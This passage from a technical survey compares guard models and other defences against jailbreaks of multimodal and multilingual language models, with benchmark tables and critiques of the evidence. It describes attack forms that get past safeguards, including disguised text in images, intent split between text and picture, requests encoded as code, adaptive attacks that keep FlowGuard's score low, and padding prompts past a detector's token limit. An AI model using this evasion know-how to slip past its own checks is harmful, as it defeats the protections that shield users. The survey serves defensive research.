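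FlowGuard took about 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 2.3 for Llama Guard 4. It needs only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some commercial services supply, whereas the correction for jailbreak-related shift described earlier needs the model's internal representations. The average ASR on GPT-4.1 mini was 10.4% when FlowGuard used this partial data.

The results do not show that FlowGuard detects conflict between modalities specifically, because it also stopped most plain harmful requests, which involve no divided intent. FlowGuard flags whatever differs from its harmless examples, which were mostly short questions about everyday photographs. It may therefore partly be detecting unusual requests, and if so, it would wrongly flag legitimate users who make them. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. On harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous, accuracy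 fell only from 82.1% to 79.5%, and the overall false positive rate was 2.4%. The tests did not cover conversations with several turns or several pictures.

### Guard models that read all the parts together

A guard model can also directly check the combination of inputs for harm. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the sentence "I want to fly" with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Neither is alarming alone, but together they suggest a risk of suicide.

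With late fusion, separate checks judge the text and the picture, and a simple rule combines their verdicts. If the rule is to flag an input when either check objects, it will miss the rooftop example unless one of the checks objects to all rooftops or to all talk of flying. Adding up risk scores works better, since two mildly worrying parts can exceed a threshold together. But no set of scores can handle every case. Suppose a user asks for a note to a child about what is in a picture:

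| Typed request | Picture of bleach | Picture of drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell her to drink this" | Harmful | Harmless |
| "Tell her never to drink this" | Harmless | Harmful |

Each sentence and each picture appears once in a harmful pair and once in a harmless one, so the two harmful pairs have the same total score as the two harmless pairs. If both harmful pairs exceed the threshold, at least one harmless pair must exceed it too.

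Early fusion avoids this limit by giving one model the text and the picture together, so its verdict can depend on how they relate. This costs more because the guard must itself be a multimodal model. Late fusion is still reasonable when the harm lies in one part of the input, and it lets developers use the best available check for each modality.

OMNIGUARD uses early fusion for text, images, video and audio. To build it, Zhu, Wen and colleagues collected over 210,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe and had larger models write an explanation for each label. They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open multimodal model, to produce a verdict, a category of harm and an explanation. An earlier method by Verma and colleagues has the same name but classifies another model's internal representations.

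The explanations mattered most for combined inputs. On each modality alone, the model trained with explanations scored only 1 to 2 points higher than the one trained with labels only. Three test sets combined text with another modality. Training with explanations improved accuracy on all three, while label-only training made the model less accurate on two of them than it was before any safety training.

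GuardReasoner-Omni, introduced in February 2026, also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it judges the user's request and the model's answer in the same pass. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained it on 181,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on cases where its verdicts had been inconsistent. They penalised long reasoning only when both verdicts were correct. The penalty cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 with no loss of accuracy, which shortens the user's wait for an answer.

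Both teams report F1 scores, which combine two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. The larger GuardReasoner-Omni model averaged 86.4 for requests across 24 test sets, compared with 62.8 for Qwen3-Omni, a bigger general-purpose model. But GuardReasoner-Omni's training data came partly from the same collections as the tests, so the model would probably score lower on unfamiliar material.

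Results on speech depend heavily on the kind of speech. The larger OMNIGUARD model had an F1 score of 87.8 on harmful and harmless prompts in synthesised speech, but 43.7 on the English part of MuTox, a set of recordings labelled for toxicity. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 45.4 on MuTox. F1 also tends to fall when harmful items are rare, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in performance. Still, a guard that passes tests on synthesised prompts may be much less reliable on other speech.

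A joint guard can receive both an image and its text and still fail to connect them. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tested vision-language models on harmless pictures with harmless captions that became harmful together. The models usually identified what was in each picture and caption but failed to work out how the combination caused harm. Training on labels improved detection of similar examples but carried over poorly to other kinds of harm.

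An independent test, *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ran 15 general models and dedicated guards, including OMNIGUARD and GuardReasoner-Omni, on about 184,000 inputs from 37 sources. The guards again struggled when an input hid its intent across modalities or used a sophisticated jailbreak. Large enough general models did well without any training as guards, so size may matter as much as specialised data.

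They also tested whether the guards' verdicts depended on the content. They replaced pictures with blank ones and recordings with silence, and paired harmless pictures, recordings and videos with phrases common in jailbreak tests. Guards often flagged these inputs as unsafe, so some of their apparent skill comes from recognising the usual wording of attacks. They may therefore block a user who innocently asks for the steps of an activity shown in a picture.

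### Checking the answer

Checking a model's output largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar forms of input. Some checks block a harmful answer, while MLLM-Protector has a second model rewrite it.

Checking the model's answer before showing it makes the user wait. The system can instead show the answer as it is written, but then it may have to withdraw it halfway through. Blocked requests also use as much computing as successful ones, because the model has already done the work of answering.

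Judging answers can be harder than judging requests. GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 72.9 for answers across eight test sets, compared with 86.4 for requests. The two averages cover different tests, but it also scored lower for answers on text alone (75.0 against 82.0). An answer may mix a warning with real instructions, or be harmful only in light of the question.

An output check must handle both the form and the language of the answer. A text classifier cannot judge a spoken or drawn answer without converting it to text, and an attacker can ask for the answer in another language or in code. Output checks therefore face some of the same problems as input checks.

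### Defences against the same attacks

Inventors tested most defences on attacks they chose themselves. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 defences on GPT-4o against the same four attacks. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful, did what the user asked and gave reasonable detail. This standard is stricter than most and produces lower attack success rates (ASRs). The table shows the ASR for 11 of the defences.

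| Defence | How it works | Request among distracting pictures | Plain writing in an image | Disguised writing in an image | Intent split between text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| AdaShield | Adds an instruction | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| UniGuard | Modifies the input | 3.5% | 6.3% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| JailGuard | Compares versions | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
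| CIDER | Compares versions | 3.2% | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% |
| ECSO | Converts to text | 13.2% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 5.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Guard on input | 19.1% | 8.5% | 55.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard on input | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% |
| QGuard | Guard on input | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | Checks output | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| ShieldLM | Checks output | 21.1% | 9.1% | 56.3% | 7.2% |
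| Llama Guard 3 | Checks output | 18.4% | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% |

The joint guards were among the best at catching split intent, as the argument for early fusion predicts. Comparing versions of the input worked well against distracting pictures but barely affected the other attacks. Disguised writing defeated most of the defences, including two of the three joint guards. Jia and colleagues describe the output checks as consistently effective, but ShieldLM, one of those checks, stopped almost none of the disguised requests.

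Llama Guard 4 also barely changed the ASR of attacks that put plain text in an image, although in tests by Yeon and colleagues it cut the ASR of such attacks on LLaVA-1.5 from 84% to 4%. The two studies used different requests and definitions of success, but the choice of model may explain much of the difference. GPT-4o already resists about 90% of these attacks, so a guard can help only with the rest, which may be borderline requests that the guard also lets through.

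QGuard and MLLM-Protector stopped nearly all the disguised writing. They may have detected the harm, or they may reject anything in that unusual format. A test on harmless requests disguised the same way would settle this. The comparison has no figures for harmless inputs, so developers cannot use its ranking to choose a defence.

Jia and colleagues also used LLaVA-1.5 to test two defences that act inside the model. Fine-tuning on safety examples that include images reduced the ASR of plain writing in an image from 15.5% to zero and that of split intent from 20.2% to 1.2%. Disguised writing succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, probably because this older model could not decode it. The gains from fine-tuning might not carry over to a model that reads images better.

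### When attackers adapt

Most published results come from tests in which the attacker does not know about the defence. A defence that blocks nearly all attacks in a familiar form may stop only a third of them, or almost none, once the attacker changes the form. When Jia and colleagues tested four attacks against 13 defences on GPT-4o, the most successful attack worked about 15% of the time against the best defence and more than 37% of the time against nine of the others.

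Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured the effect directly on one guard, WildGuard. It blocked all 100 requests when they were typed plainly, but only 28 to 30 when they were encoded, for example as a programming exercise. It blocked 98 when the test system gave it the original request behind each encoded one, which no real defender would have. They also found that several published testing tools could make this mistake without the user noticing. In the most extreme case, correcting it reduced the measured benefit of ECSO from 63 percentage points to 3, and the remaining 3 points could be due to chance.

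Yeon and colleagues tested FlowGuard against an attacker who knew how it worked and had full access to the protected model. The attacker tried to get a harmful answer while keeping FlowGuard's four numbers close to their harmless average. FlowGuard flags inputs with an abnormality score above 0.5. Without concealment, the attacks scored 0.82, and 94.5% of them would have produced harmful answers if nothing had blocked them. With strong concealment, the score fell to 0.48, but only 6.8% of the attacks worked.

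Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot be both successful and inconspicuous, but this is less clear at moderate concealment, where 42.1% of attacks worked and the score was 0.61. A randomly chosen attack at that setting looked more abnormal than a randomly chosen harmless input only 78% of the time, so some attacks may well have scored below the threshold. The experiment included no setting between moderate and strong concealment, where the score crosses the threshold and an attacker would have most to gain. The attacker also aimed at the harmless average rather than at the detector's actual score, so a better-designed attack might do more damage.

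## How can a defence learned in one language cover others?

Developers have built and tested most of these defences in English. To protect someone who writes in Swahili, a developer can translate the message into English before checking it, train a guard model on Swahili examples, or change how the model represents requests so that a safeguard built for English also works in Swahili.

### Translating into English first

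Translate-then-check uses a translation program to turn a message into English and an English classifier to label the result, so the developer needs no labelled examples in the original language. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on toxic comments in 17 languages, measuring how often a classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best off-the-shelf classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. In seven languages, the method was also compared with a classifier trained on data like the test data, and it did better in three.

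Picking the best combination after seeing the results favours translation, because translation offered more combinations to pick from. But when the researchers used the same classifier with and without translation, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. A bigger limitation is that toxic comments differ from jailbreaks. A polite request for help with fraud contains no insults, and many jailbreaks are long and oddly formatted, which makes them harder to translate.

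Translation can change a classifier's verdict in either direction. The Spanish word *bomba* means both "bomb" and "pump", so a farmer's question about installing a pump could reach the classifier as a question about installing a bomb. In Mexican slang, *quebrar*, literally "to break", can mean "to kill", and a literal translation would hide the threat. Many slurs have no English equivalent. In mixed-language messages, a translator that expects one language may also skip or misread words from another. In tests by Rastogi and colleagues, translating mixed prompts fully into English changed many of the filters' verdicts.

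A translator with safety training may also refuse to translate harmful text, so the classifier never receives it. Bell and colleagues found this with Llama 3.1-8B. Fine-tuning the model on translation examples reduced refusals in every language, and it then translated every text in a manually checked sample of earlier refusals. Detection improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones, but got worse in some low-resource languages.

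Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translators, so it helps least the users whom English-centred safeguards already serve worst. Even so, in six of seven low-resource languages, translating a comment and passing it to a small English classifier was more accurate than using Llama 3.1-8B as the judge, though a larger judge might do better. Translating before checking is still a reasonable choice where translation is good, the developer has no local training data, and users can wait for the translation.

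### Training a guard model on many languages

A guard model trained on several languages avoids the translation step. Meta's Llama Guard supports eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025). *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extended coverage to 17, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Polish and Thai, using 1.91 million training examples. About 1.47 million came from WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and its machine translations, and the other 0.43 million from real conversations with chatbots.

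AI models labelled the English examples, and the researchers copied each label to the translations. They then paid annotators to check 50 examples per language. Translation preserved the labels well: the majority verdict on an English text almost always matched the verdict on its translation (an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But the labels were open to dispute, because individual annotators agreed with one another much less about what was harmful (0.46).

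The best PolyGuard model scored 87.1 for harmful requests on a test that shared a source with much of its training data, against 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. PolyGuard's lead was smaller on tests from other sources, where it averaged 74.9 and the best rival averaged 70.5. On one of these tests, XSafety, its score fell from 72 in English to 35 in other languages, and most rivals' scores also fell by at least half.

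Kumar and colleagues recommend combining translated examples with real conversations, but their results suggest that the real conversations matter more than you would expect from their number. A version trained only on the 0.43 million real conversations did about as well on the outside tests as one trained on everything. With a different base model, the version trained only on real conversations did better. This may be partly because those tests are more like the real conversations than the translations. Removing poor translations from the training data did not reliably help.

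DuoGuard, which Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, makes its own examples in languages where data are short. One model, the generator, rewrites an existing example in French, German or Spanish and tries to keep it harmful or harmless as before. A small classifier then labels the new version. The generator's reward is

reward = −log P(correct label)

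where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If P is 0.9, the reward is 0.11, and if P is 0.2, it is 1.61, so the generator learns to write examples that the classifier gets wrong. The researchers add those examples to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat.

Deng, Yang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this contest settles into an equilibrium. In practice, the generator can also get a high reward by writing a harmless text when it should have written a harmful one, because the classifier is then marked wrong for correctly labelling the text harmless. They therefore filter the generated examples.

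The original data contained about 2.1 million examples, 81% of them in English. DuoGuard has 0.5 billion parameters and takes 16 milliseconds per input, compared with 59 for Llama Guard 3. It averaged an F1 score of 74.9 in English and between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other three languages, while Llama Guard 3 scored 63.4 in English and 61.3 in German. DuoGuard was partly meant to reduce false positives, but it did worse than Llama Guard 3 (82.3 against 88.4 in English) on XSTest, a set that includes many harmless questions that sound dangerous.

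DuoGuard did not generalise far beyond its four languages. When Kumar and colleagues tested it on toxic Ukrainian texts, it caught fewer than 1%. PolyGuard caught 65%, although it was not trained on Ukrainian either. Its training data did include the related languages Russian, Polish and Czech, which may have helped. PolyGuard caught only 46% of toxic Thai texts despite being trained on Thai, though the Thai and Ukrainian test sets differ in more than language.

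Newer guard models aim to use less training data or to explain their verdicts. *MrGuard* (2025) presents a model that writes out its reasoning and is trained by reinforcement learning, with the examples arranged in a curriculum. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it improved average F1 by more than 15% across eight languages and handled mixed-language prompts well. Their review also describes ConsistentGuard, which outperformed larger classifiers with only 1,000 training examples. The review reports that CREST (Bansal and Mishra, 2026) trains on a few carefully chosen languages and generalises broadly to others, and that Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a safety test in 14 languages from regional regulations, along with a guard model.

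### Learning a shared safety prompt

Developers often put a written safety instruction before the user's message, but its effect varies by language and model, as Atil and colleagues found with their self-checking prompt. A soft prompt replaces the written words with lists of numbers, which can take any values instead of having to match tokens in the vocabulary. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

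Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*, start from an English safety instruction and train it on the same requests in English, Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish. Each language takes a turn at the centre while the other four act as helpers. Training adjusts the soft prompt to minimise

total loss = harmfulness loss + refusal loss + 0.001 × language gap + 0.001 × side effects

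The harmfulness loss is low when the model's representations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal loss is low when the representations of harmful requests move towards refusal and those of harmless requests move away from it. The language gap is the distance between a request's representation in the central language and the average of its representations in the other four. The last term penalises other changes to the representation, because they could make the model less useful.

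The table shows average attack success rates over the five languages on 100 AdvBench requests.

| Model | No instruction | Written instruction | Soft prompt, trained in English | Soft prompt, trained on translations | Collaborative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68.2% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 19.0% | 11.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 59.4% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 18.2% | 24.6% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

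Training in English alone made Qwen2.5 less safe on average, mainly because its Greek answers became less safe. Adding translations to the training data improved safety, and the collaborative method improved it further. Even with that method, OpenChat gave unsafe answers to 33% of Greek requests, compared with 2% of English ones. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. It is an older guard model that may miss harmful answers in Irish or Greek, so the true rates could be higher.

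Li and colleagues report fewer false refusals and little loss of general ability. But Mistral's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on ordinary tasks fell from 29.6% to 25.2%, which users might notice. The method also worked to some degree in Italian and Arabic, which were not in the training data, but both have far more text available than Irish. A developer needs access to the model's internals to train a soft prompt, and must train a new one for each model. After training, the method adds only a short prompt to each request.

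### Grouping requests by intent

MLJailDe, a small detector that runs separately from the model it protects, is meant to represent prompts by whether they are jailbreaks, regardless of language. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with 540 English training prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and used a language model to translate them into ten languages, including Bengali, Burmese, Swahili and Tamil. They kept a translation only if it matched the original when translated back and still served its purpose, which for a jailbreak meant getting a harmful answer from a model. This left 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks.

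The detector turns each prompt into a list of 128 numbers. Let s(i, j) be the similarity between the lists for prompts i and j, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical in direction. For a prompt i and another prompt p of the same kind, the contrastive loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s(i, p) / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j) / 0.1) ]

where the sum covers every other prompt in the batch. The loss is small when i is much closer to p than to prompts of the other kind. Training averages it over all choices of p.

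Suppose a batch contains an English jailbreak, its Swahili translation and a harmless English request. At first, the jailbreak might have a similarity of 0.2 to its translation and 0.6 to the harmless request, because that request is also in English. The loss for the English jailbreak is then −log [e² / (e² + e⁶)], or about 4.0. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.0003.

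The detector treats all jailbreaks as one category, so it also pulls a jailbreak about fraud towards one about weapons. When Jiang and colleagues pulled together only translations of the same prompt, the detector caught every jailbreak but wrongly flagged many more harmless prompts. The detector therefore learns something closer to "jailbreak or not" than to a detailed representation of intent.

The test used 30 new jailbreaks and 30 new harmless prompts, each in 11 languages. MLJailDe caught 321 of the 330 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1 of the 330 harmless prompts, an F1 score of 98.5%. That was the best of five runs, which averaged 97.3%. GPT-5, asked only whether each prompt was safe, caught 329 jailbreaks but wrongly flagged about 30 harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 330 and wrongly flagged about 56. MLJailDe processed 38 prompts per second, hundreds of times as many as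 either model.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the translated data rather than the contrastive loss. Trained only on English, MLJailDe caught 35 jailbreaks, barely more than the 30 that were in English. An ordinary classifier with the same underlying model but no contrastive loss reached an F1 score of 96.8% with the translated data, within the range of MLJailDe's five runs. Filtering the translations made a similarly small difference, since unfiltered ones gave 96.7%.

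To test MLJailDe on unfamiliar languages, the researchers removed one language at a time from its training data. The average F1 score on the missing language was 97.1%, with a low of 87.7% in Burmese. These scores are high, but they come from the same 60 prompts in every language. Even if MLJailDe flagged none of 30 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be about 10%. It also processes at most 512 tokens, while prompts in the speed test averaged 1,526, so an attacker might get past it by opening with a long harmless passage.

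### Using English as a proxy inside the model

Safety training can draw on what a model already knows in English. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first tested whether the language of the question or that of the answer matters more. Llama 3-8B gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of harmful requests when both were in a low-resource language. The rate fell to 13.0% when only the question was in English, and to 2.9% when only the answer was. The model seems to recognise many harmful requests in low-resource languages but not to have learned to refuse in them, which fits what Aziz and colleagues found inside other models.

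The E-Proxy method pairs a harmful request in English, plus the instruction "Please answer in Swahili", with a standard refusal in Swahili. The English wording activates the model's existing tendency to refuse, and training links that tendency to Swahili answers. For low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese, English words like "sorry" appeared among the model's most likely next tokens about four times as often with these prompts as with translated ones. The training set contained 500 examples, made up of 50 requests in ten versions each.

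The table compares E-Proxy with ordinary training on translated requests and refusals. It shows unsafe answers to MultiJail requests written in the target language and correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers, all languages | Unsafe answers, low-resource | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, no added training | 10.9% | 25.1% | 61% | 47.0% |
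| Llama 3-8B, translated examples | 1.1% | 2.0% | 56% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3-8B, E-Proxy | 0.2% | 0.1% | 61% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no added training | 22.4% | 29.7% | 47% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B, translated examples | 2.2% | 4.0% | 48% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B, E-Proxy | 0.9% | 1.0% | 48% | 30.6% |

Training on translated examples and training with E-Proxy both stopped nearly all the attacks. The main difference is that translated examples reduced Llama's accuracy in other languages to about the level of guessing among four options, while E-Proxy preserved most of it. Neither reduced DeepSeek's accuracy much.

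However, multiple-choice questions are a poor test for false positives. A model trained on hundreds of refusals might also refuse a harmless question about poisons or knives, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues did not measure this. The quality of the refusals matters too. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers trained three open models to copy another model's responses to about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, this raised the attack success rate by up to 16.6 points because some copied refusals were ambiguous. E-Proxy avoids this problem by using standard refusals.

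Other methods change the model without teaching it new refusals in each language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe two that require no retraining. Shin and Hwang's method copies safety-related layers from a well-aligned model into a model specialised in a low-resource language, while Liang and colleagues' method calculates a small edit to the model's parameters. Both improved safety with little loss of general ability.

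### Choosing between the methods

No study has compared all six methods on the same attacks, so the table covers their practical differences, not their relative strength.

| Method | Training data | Cost in use | Languages outside training | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-then-check | None in the target language | One translation per message | Depends on the translator | Not reported separately |
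| PolyGuard | 1.91 million examples | One run of a guard model with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Caught 65% of toxic Ukrainian texts | Not reported separately |
| DuoGuard | About 2.1 million examples, plus generated ones | 16 milliseconds per input | Caught under 1% of toxic Ukrainian texts | Worse than Llama Guard 3 on XSTest |
| Multilingual Collaborative Defense | The same requests in five languages | A short extra prompt | Some benefit in Italian and Arabic | Fewer, according to its developers |
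| MLJailDe | 3,471 examples | About 26 milliseconds per input | Average F1 of 97.1% | 1 of 330 harmless prompts |
| E-Proxy | 500 examples | None | Not tested | Not tested on sensitive questions |

A company that uses someone else's model through an online service usually cannot change the model's parameters or add a soft prompt, so it needs translation or a separate guard. A developer with full access can combine methods, for example by training the model with E-Proxy and checking its inputs with PolyGuard. E-Proxy needs few enough resources to try first, but the developer should test the trained model on harmless questions in every language before releasing it.

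### What a shared representation can miss

All these methods need a model that can process the target language. *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) reports that the internal directions linked to refusal are parallel across languages, which helps explain why training in one language can work in another. But a shared direction helps little if the model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests along it, as Ivanova found in Bashkir and Tajik.

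Training on more translated examples may not help every model. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on their translated data, its F1 score rose from 48% to 95%, but the older Qwen2.5's score fell from 47% to 45%. They suggest that Qwen2.5 had learned too little of these languages in pretraining to use the examples. A developer can check for this before fine-tuning by measuring how similarly a model represents translations of the same sentence. The U-Score, which is used to choose a layer for detecting harm, is based on the same idea.

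Making a defence treat languages alike can also erase differences that matter. Suppose a Korean phrase is a threat but its literal translations are innocent. The language-gap term in Multilingual Collaborative Defense penalises the difference between the Korean version and the others, although a safeguard needs that difference to detect the threat. PolyGuard similarly copies labels across translations, so a request that is harmless in the United States but would help someone break the law in Thailand is still labelled harmless in Thai.

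Translated tests cannot reveal such errors, because they assign the same correct answer to every version of a prompt. The best evidence of the problem comes from guard models built for one place. Lemofouet and colleagues report that LionGuard 2's developers found their Singapore content filter became less accurate when they added simple translations to its training data. CultureGuard instead adapts English examples to each culture before training on them.

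## Can one detector cover all languages and forms of input?

A defence that handles typed Swahili may still miss Swahili written in a picture, and building a separate defence for every combination of language and form of input would be impractical. Developers have tried two ways of covering many combinations with one detector. One is to use the representations that the protected model already computes, because these may be similar for a request, its translation and a picture of it. The other is to train a separate guard model on many languages and on pictures.

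### Choosing a layer

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *OMNIGUARD*, which shares only its name with the guard model of December 2025. They first look for the layer at which the language of a sentence matters least. At each layer, they average a sentence's representation over its tokens and compare sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The U-Score of a layer is

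U-Score = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − [1/(N(N − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the representation of the i-th of N English sentences, and lᵢ is the representation of its translation. The first term is the average similarity between each sentence and its translation, and the second is the average similarity of pairs that are not translations of each other.

Suppose that at one layer matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.85 and non-matching pairs 0.35, which gives a U-Score of 0.50. At another layer the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, which gives 0.05. Translations are closer together at the second layer, but so are sentences with different meanings. A Swahili request for a bomb recipe would be almost as close to an English cake recipe as to its own English version, so a classifier trained on English examples would have little basis for classifying it. The first layer is the better choice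 because similarity there depends mostly on meaning.

The same formula works for other forms of input, with a picture and its caption, or a recording and its transcript, in place of the two sentences.

The U-Score is computed from ordinary sentences, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a layer separates harmful from harmless requests. Verma and colleagues therefore compared classifiers trained at different layers of one model. On four sets of texts, the classifier at the layer with the highest U-Score averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 64.4% at an early layer, 68.3% at a later one and 59.1% at the last.

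### One method, three detectors

The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. It takes the averaged representation from the chosen layer and labels the input harmful or harmless, while the underlying model stays unchanged. Verma and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each form of input, each on a different model.

| Input | Underlying model | Layer | Training examples | Average accuracy |
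|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 3.3-70B | 57 of 81 | 2,800 English texts and their translations | 86.2% in 53 natural languages, 73.1% in 20 ciphers |
| Images | Molmo-7B | 22 of 28 | 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless pairs of image and text | 88.3% |
| Audio | LLaMA-Omni 8B | 21 of 32 | The English texts, read by a speech synthesiser | 93.1% |

For text, the researchers trained the detector on only half of the 73 languages and ciphers (encodings such as Base64 and shifted alphabets). On seven translated test sets, its accuracy was 84.9% across all 73 and 81.9% on those left out of training. That small drop is good evidence that the chosen layer represents harm similarly across languages.

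The table describes three separate detectors built with the same method. A classifier trained on Llama's representations cannot use Molmo's, because the numbers mean different things in different models. To build a single detector, a developer would need one model that accepts every form of input and has a layer that represents the same content similarly across languages, pictures and sounds. Verma and colleagues did not test whether such a layer exists. They also ran their multilingual tests only on text, so it is unknown whether the image classifier would catch a request written in Bengali, or whether the audio classifier would catch one spoken in Swahili.

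### How much of the accuracy is real?

Many of the test sets contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Another classifier in the comparison flagged almost nothing, so its accuracy shows which sets these are. It scored below 1% on nine of the 13 text sets and between 39% and 50% on the other four, which must therefore contain many harmless examples.

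OMNIGUARD's accuracy was 87% to 95% on the nine test sets containing only harmful inputs, but 69% to 77% on the four that mix harmful and harmless ones. PolyGuard, the guard model for 17 languages, was slightly more accurate than OMNIGUARD on all four mixed sets. So OMNIGUARD's overall lead comes from tests in which flagging too much doesn't lower the score.

The same doubt applies to the image results. The classifier trained on about six times as many harmful examples as harmless ones, and the main results include no false positive rate. Accuracy averaged 88.3% across the 11 image tests, but it was only 0.4% on the test that used pictures of Base64 text and at least 89% on each of the other ten.

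That failure may come from the underlying model, since such a detector relies on the model's internal representation of its input. In the text tests, OMNIGUARD tended to be more accurate in languages where Llama was better at classifying sentences as positive or negative. Safety-by-failure makes this less of a problem in languages that the model can barely process. The dangerous cases are those where the model can process the input well enough to answer but does not represent harm clearly.

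The classifier can also fail on a new format. When the researchers hid requests in computer code, a version trained only on English was right about half the time. Fewer than five examples of each format raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. A defender can therefore fix such a gap quickly, but only after noticing it. All the tests used fixed sets of attacks, with no attacker trying to evade the classifier.

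The main advantage of this design is speed. It reuses representations that the model computes anyway, so OMNIGUARD took 0.04 seconds in a speed test, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest guard model. However, like the correction for jailbreak-related shift, it needs access to the model's internals.

### Nemotron: a separate guard for text and pictures

A separate guard model can protect any system whose inputs and outputs the developer can intercept. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Content Safety in March 2026 and version 3.5 in June. Both are fine-tuned versions of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They take a written prompt, optionally one picture and a model's answer, and label the prompt and the answer as safe or unsafe. Version 3.5 can also apply a developer's own policy and explain its verdict.

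Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, describe the training and tests. Three of the results show how uneven its performance is:

| Test | Content | Published score | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya red-teaming | Text in eight languages | F1 of 0.97 | 94% |
| XSafety | Text in ten languages | F1 of 0.72 | 56% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Pictures with English text | Accuracy of 0.55 | 55% |

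The published scores mix two measures, which makes the last two results look further apart than they are. When every item in a test is harmful, precision is 1, and the share caught, r, is related to F1 by

F1 = 2r / (1 + r), or r = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.72 therefore means that the guard missed nearly half of the harmful prompts. Rivals did no better on XSafety, where Qwen3Guard caught 51% and PolyGuard 50%. Singh and colleagues report a higher F1, 0.74, for another rival, Granite Guardian, but they also report that it caught only 38%. That would limit its F1 to 0.55, so one of the two reported figures must be wrong.

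Results for the same test can differ greatly between studies. PolyGuard caught 96% of the XSafety prompts when Verma and colleagues tested it, nearly twice the share that Singh and colleagues found. The gap on MM-SafetyBench is similar, with 99.8% for OMNIGUARD and 55% for Nemotron. These two figures don't show which detector is better, because OMNIGUARD may also flag many harmless pictures.

NVIDIA measured Nemotron's false positives on three sets of ordinary questions about pictures. According to the model card, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the guard wrongly flagged 3% of 10,500 university-level questions, 6% of 5,188 questions about documents and 0.1% of 3,088 questions about school science diagrams. Singh and colleagues suggest that the guard does worst on documents because they can resemble private information. None of the three sets was designed to test harmless pictures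 that look dangerous, which would be harder.

The image training data was originally in English. Annotators paired real photographs, or text on a plain background, with prompts, and NVIDIA then used Google Translate to translate the human-written prompts into other languages. The guard was therefore trained on pictures with non-English questions, which few guard models have been. But NVIDIA does not mention translating any text inside the pictures.

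### Nine, twelve or 140 languages?

NVIDIA's documents differ on which languages the guard supports. The March model's card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, lists nine: English, Spanish, Mandarin, German, French, Hindi, Japanese, Arabic and Thai. The June model's card and paper list 12, adding Dutch, Italian and Korean. The launch announcement, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), also lists 12, but with Russian and Portuguese in place of Thai and Dutch.

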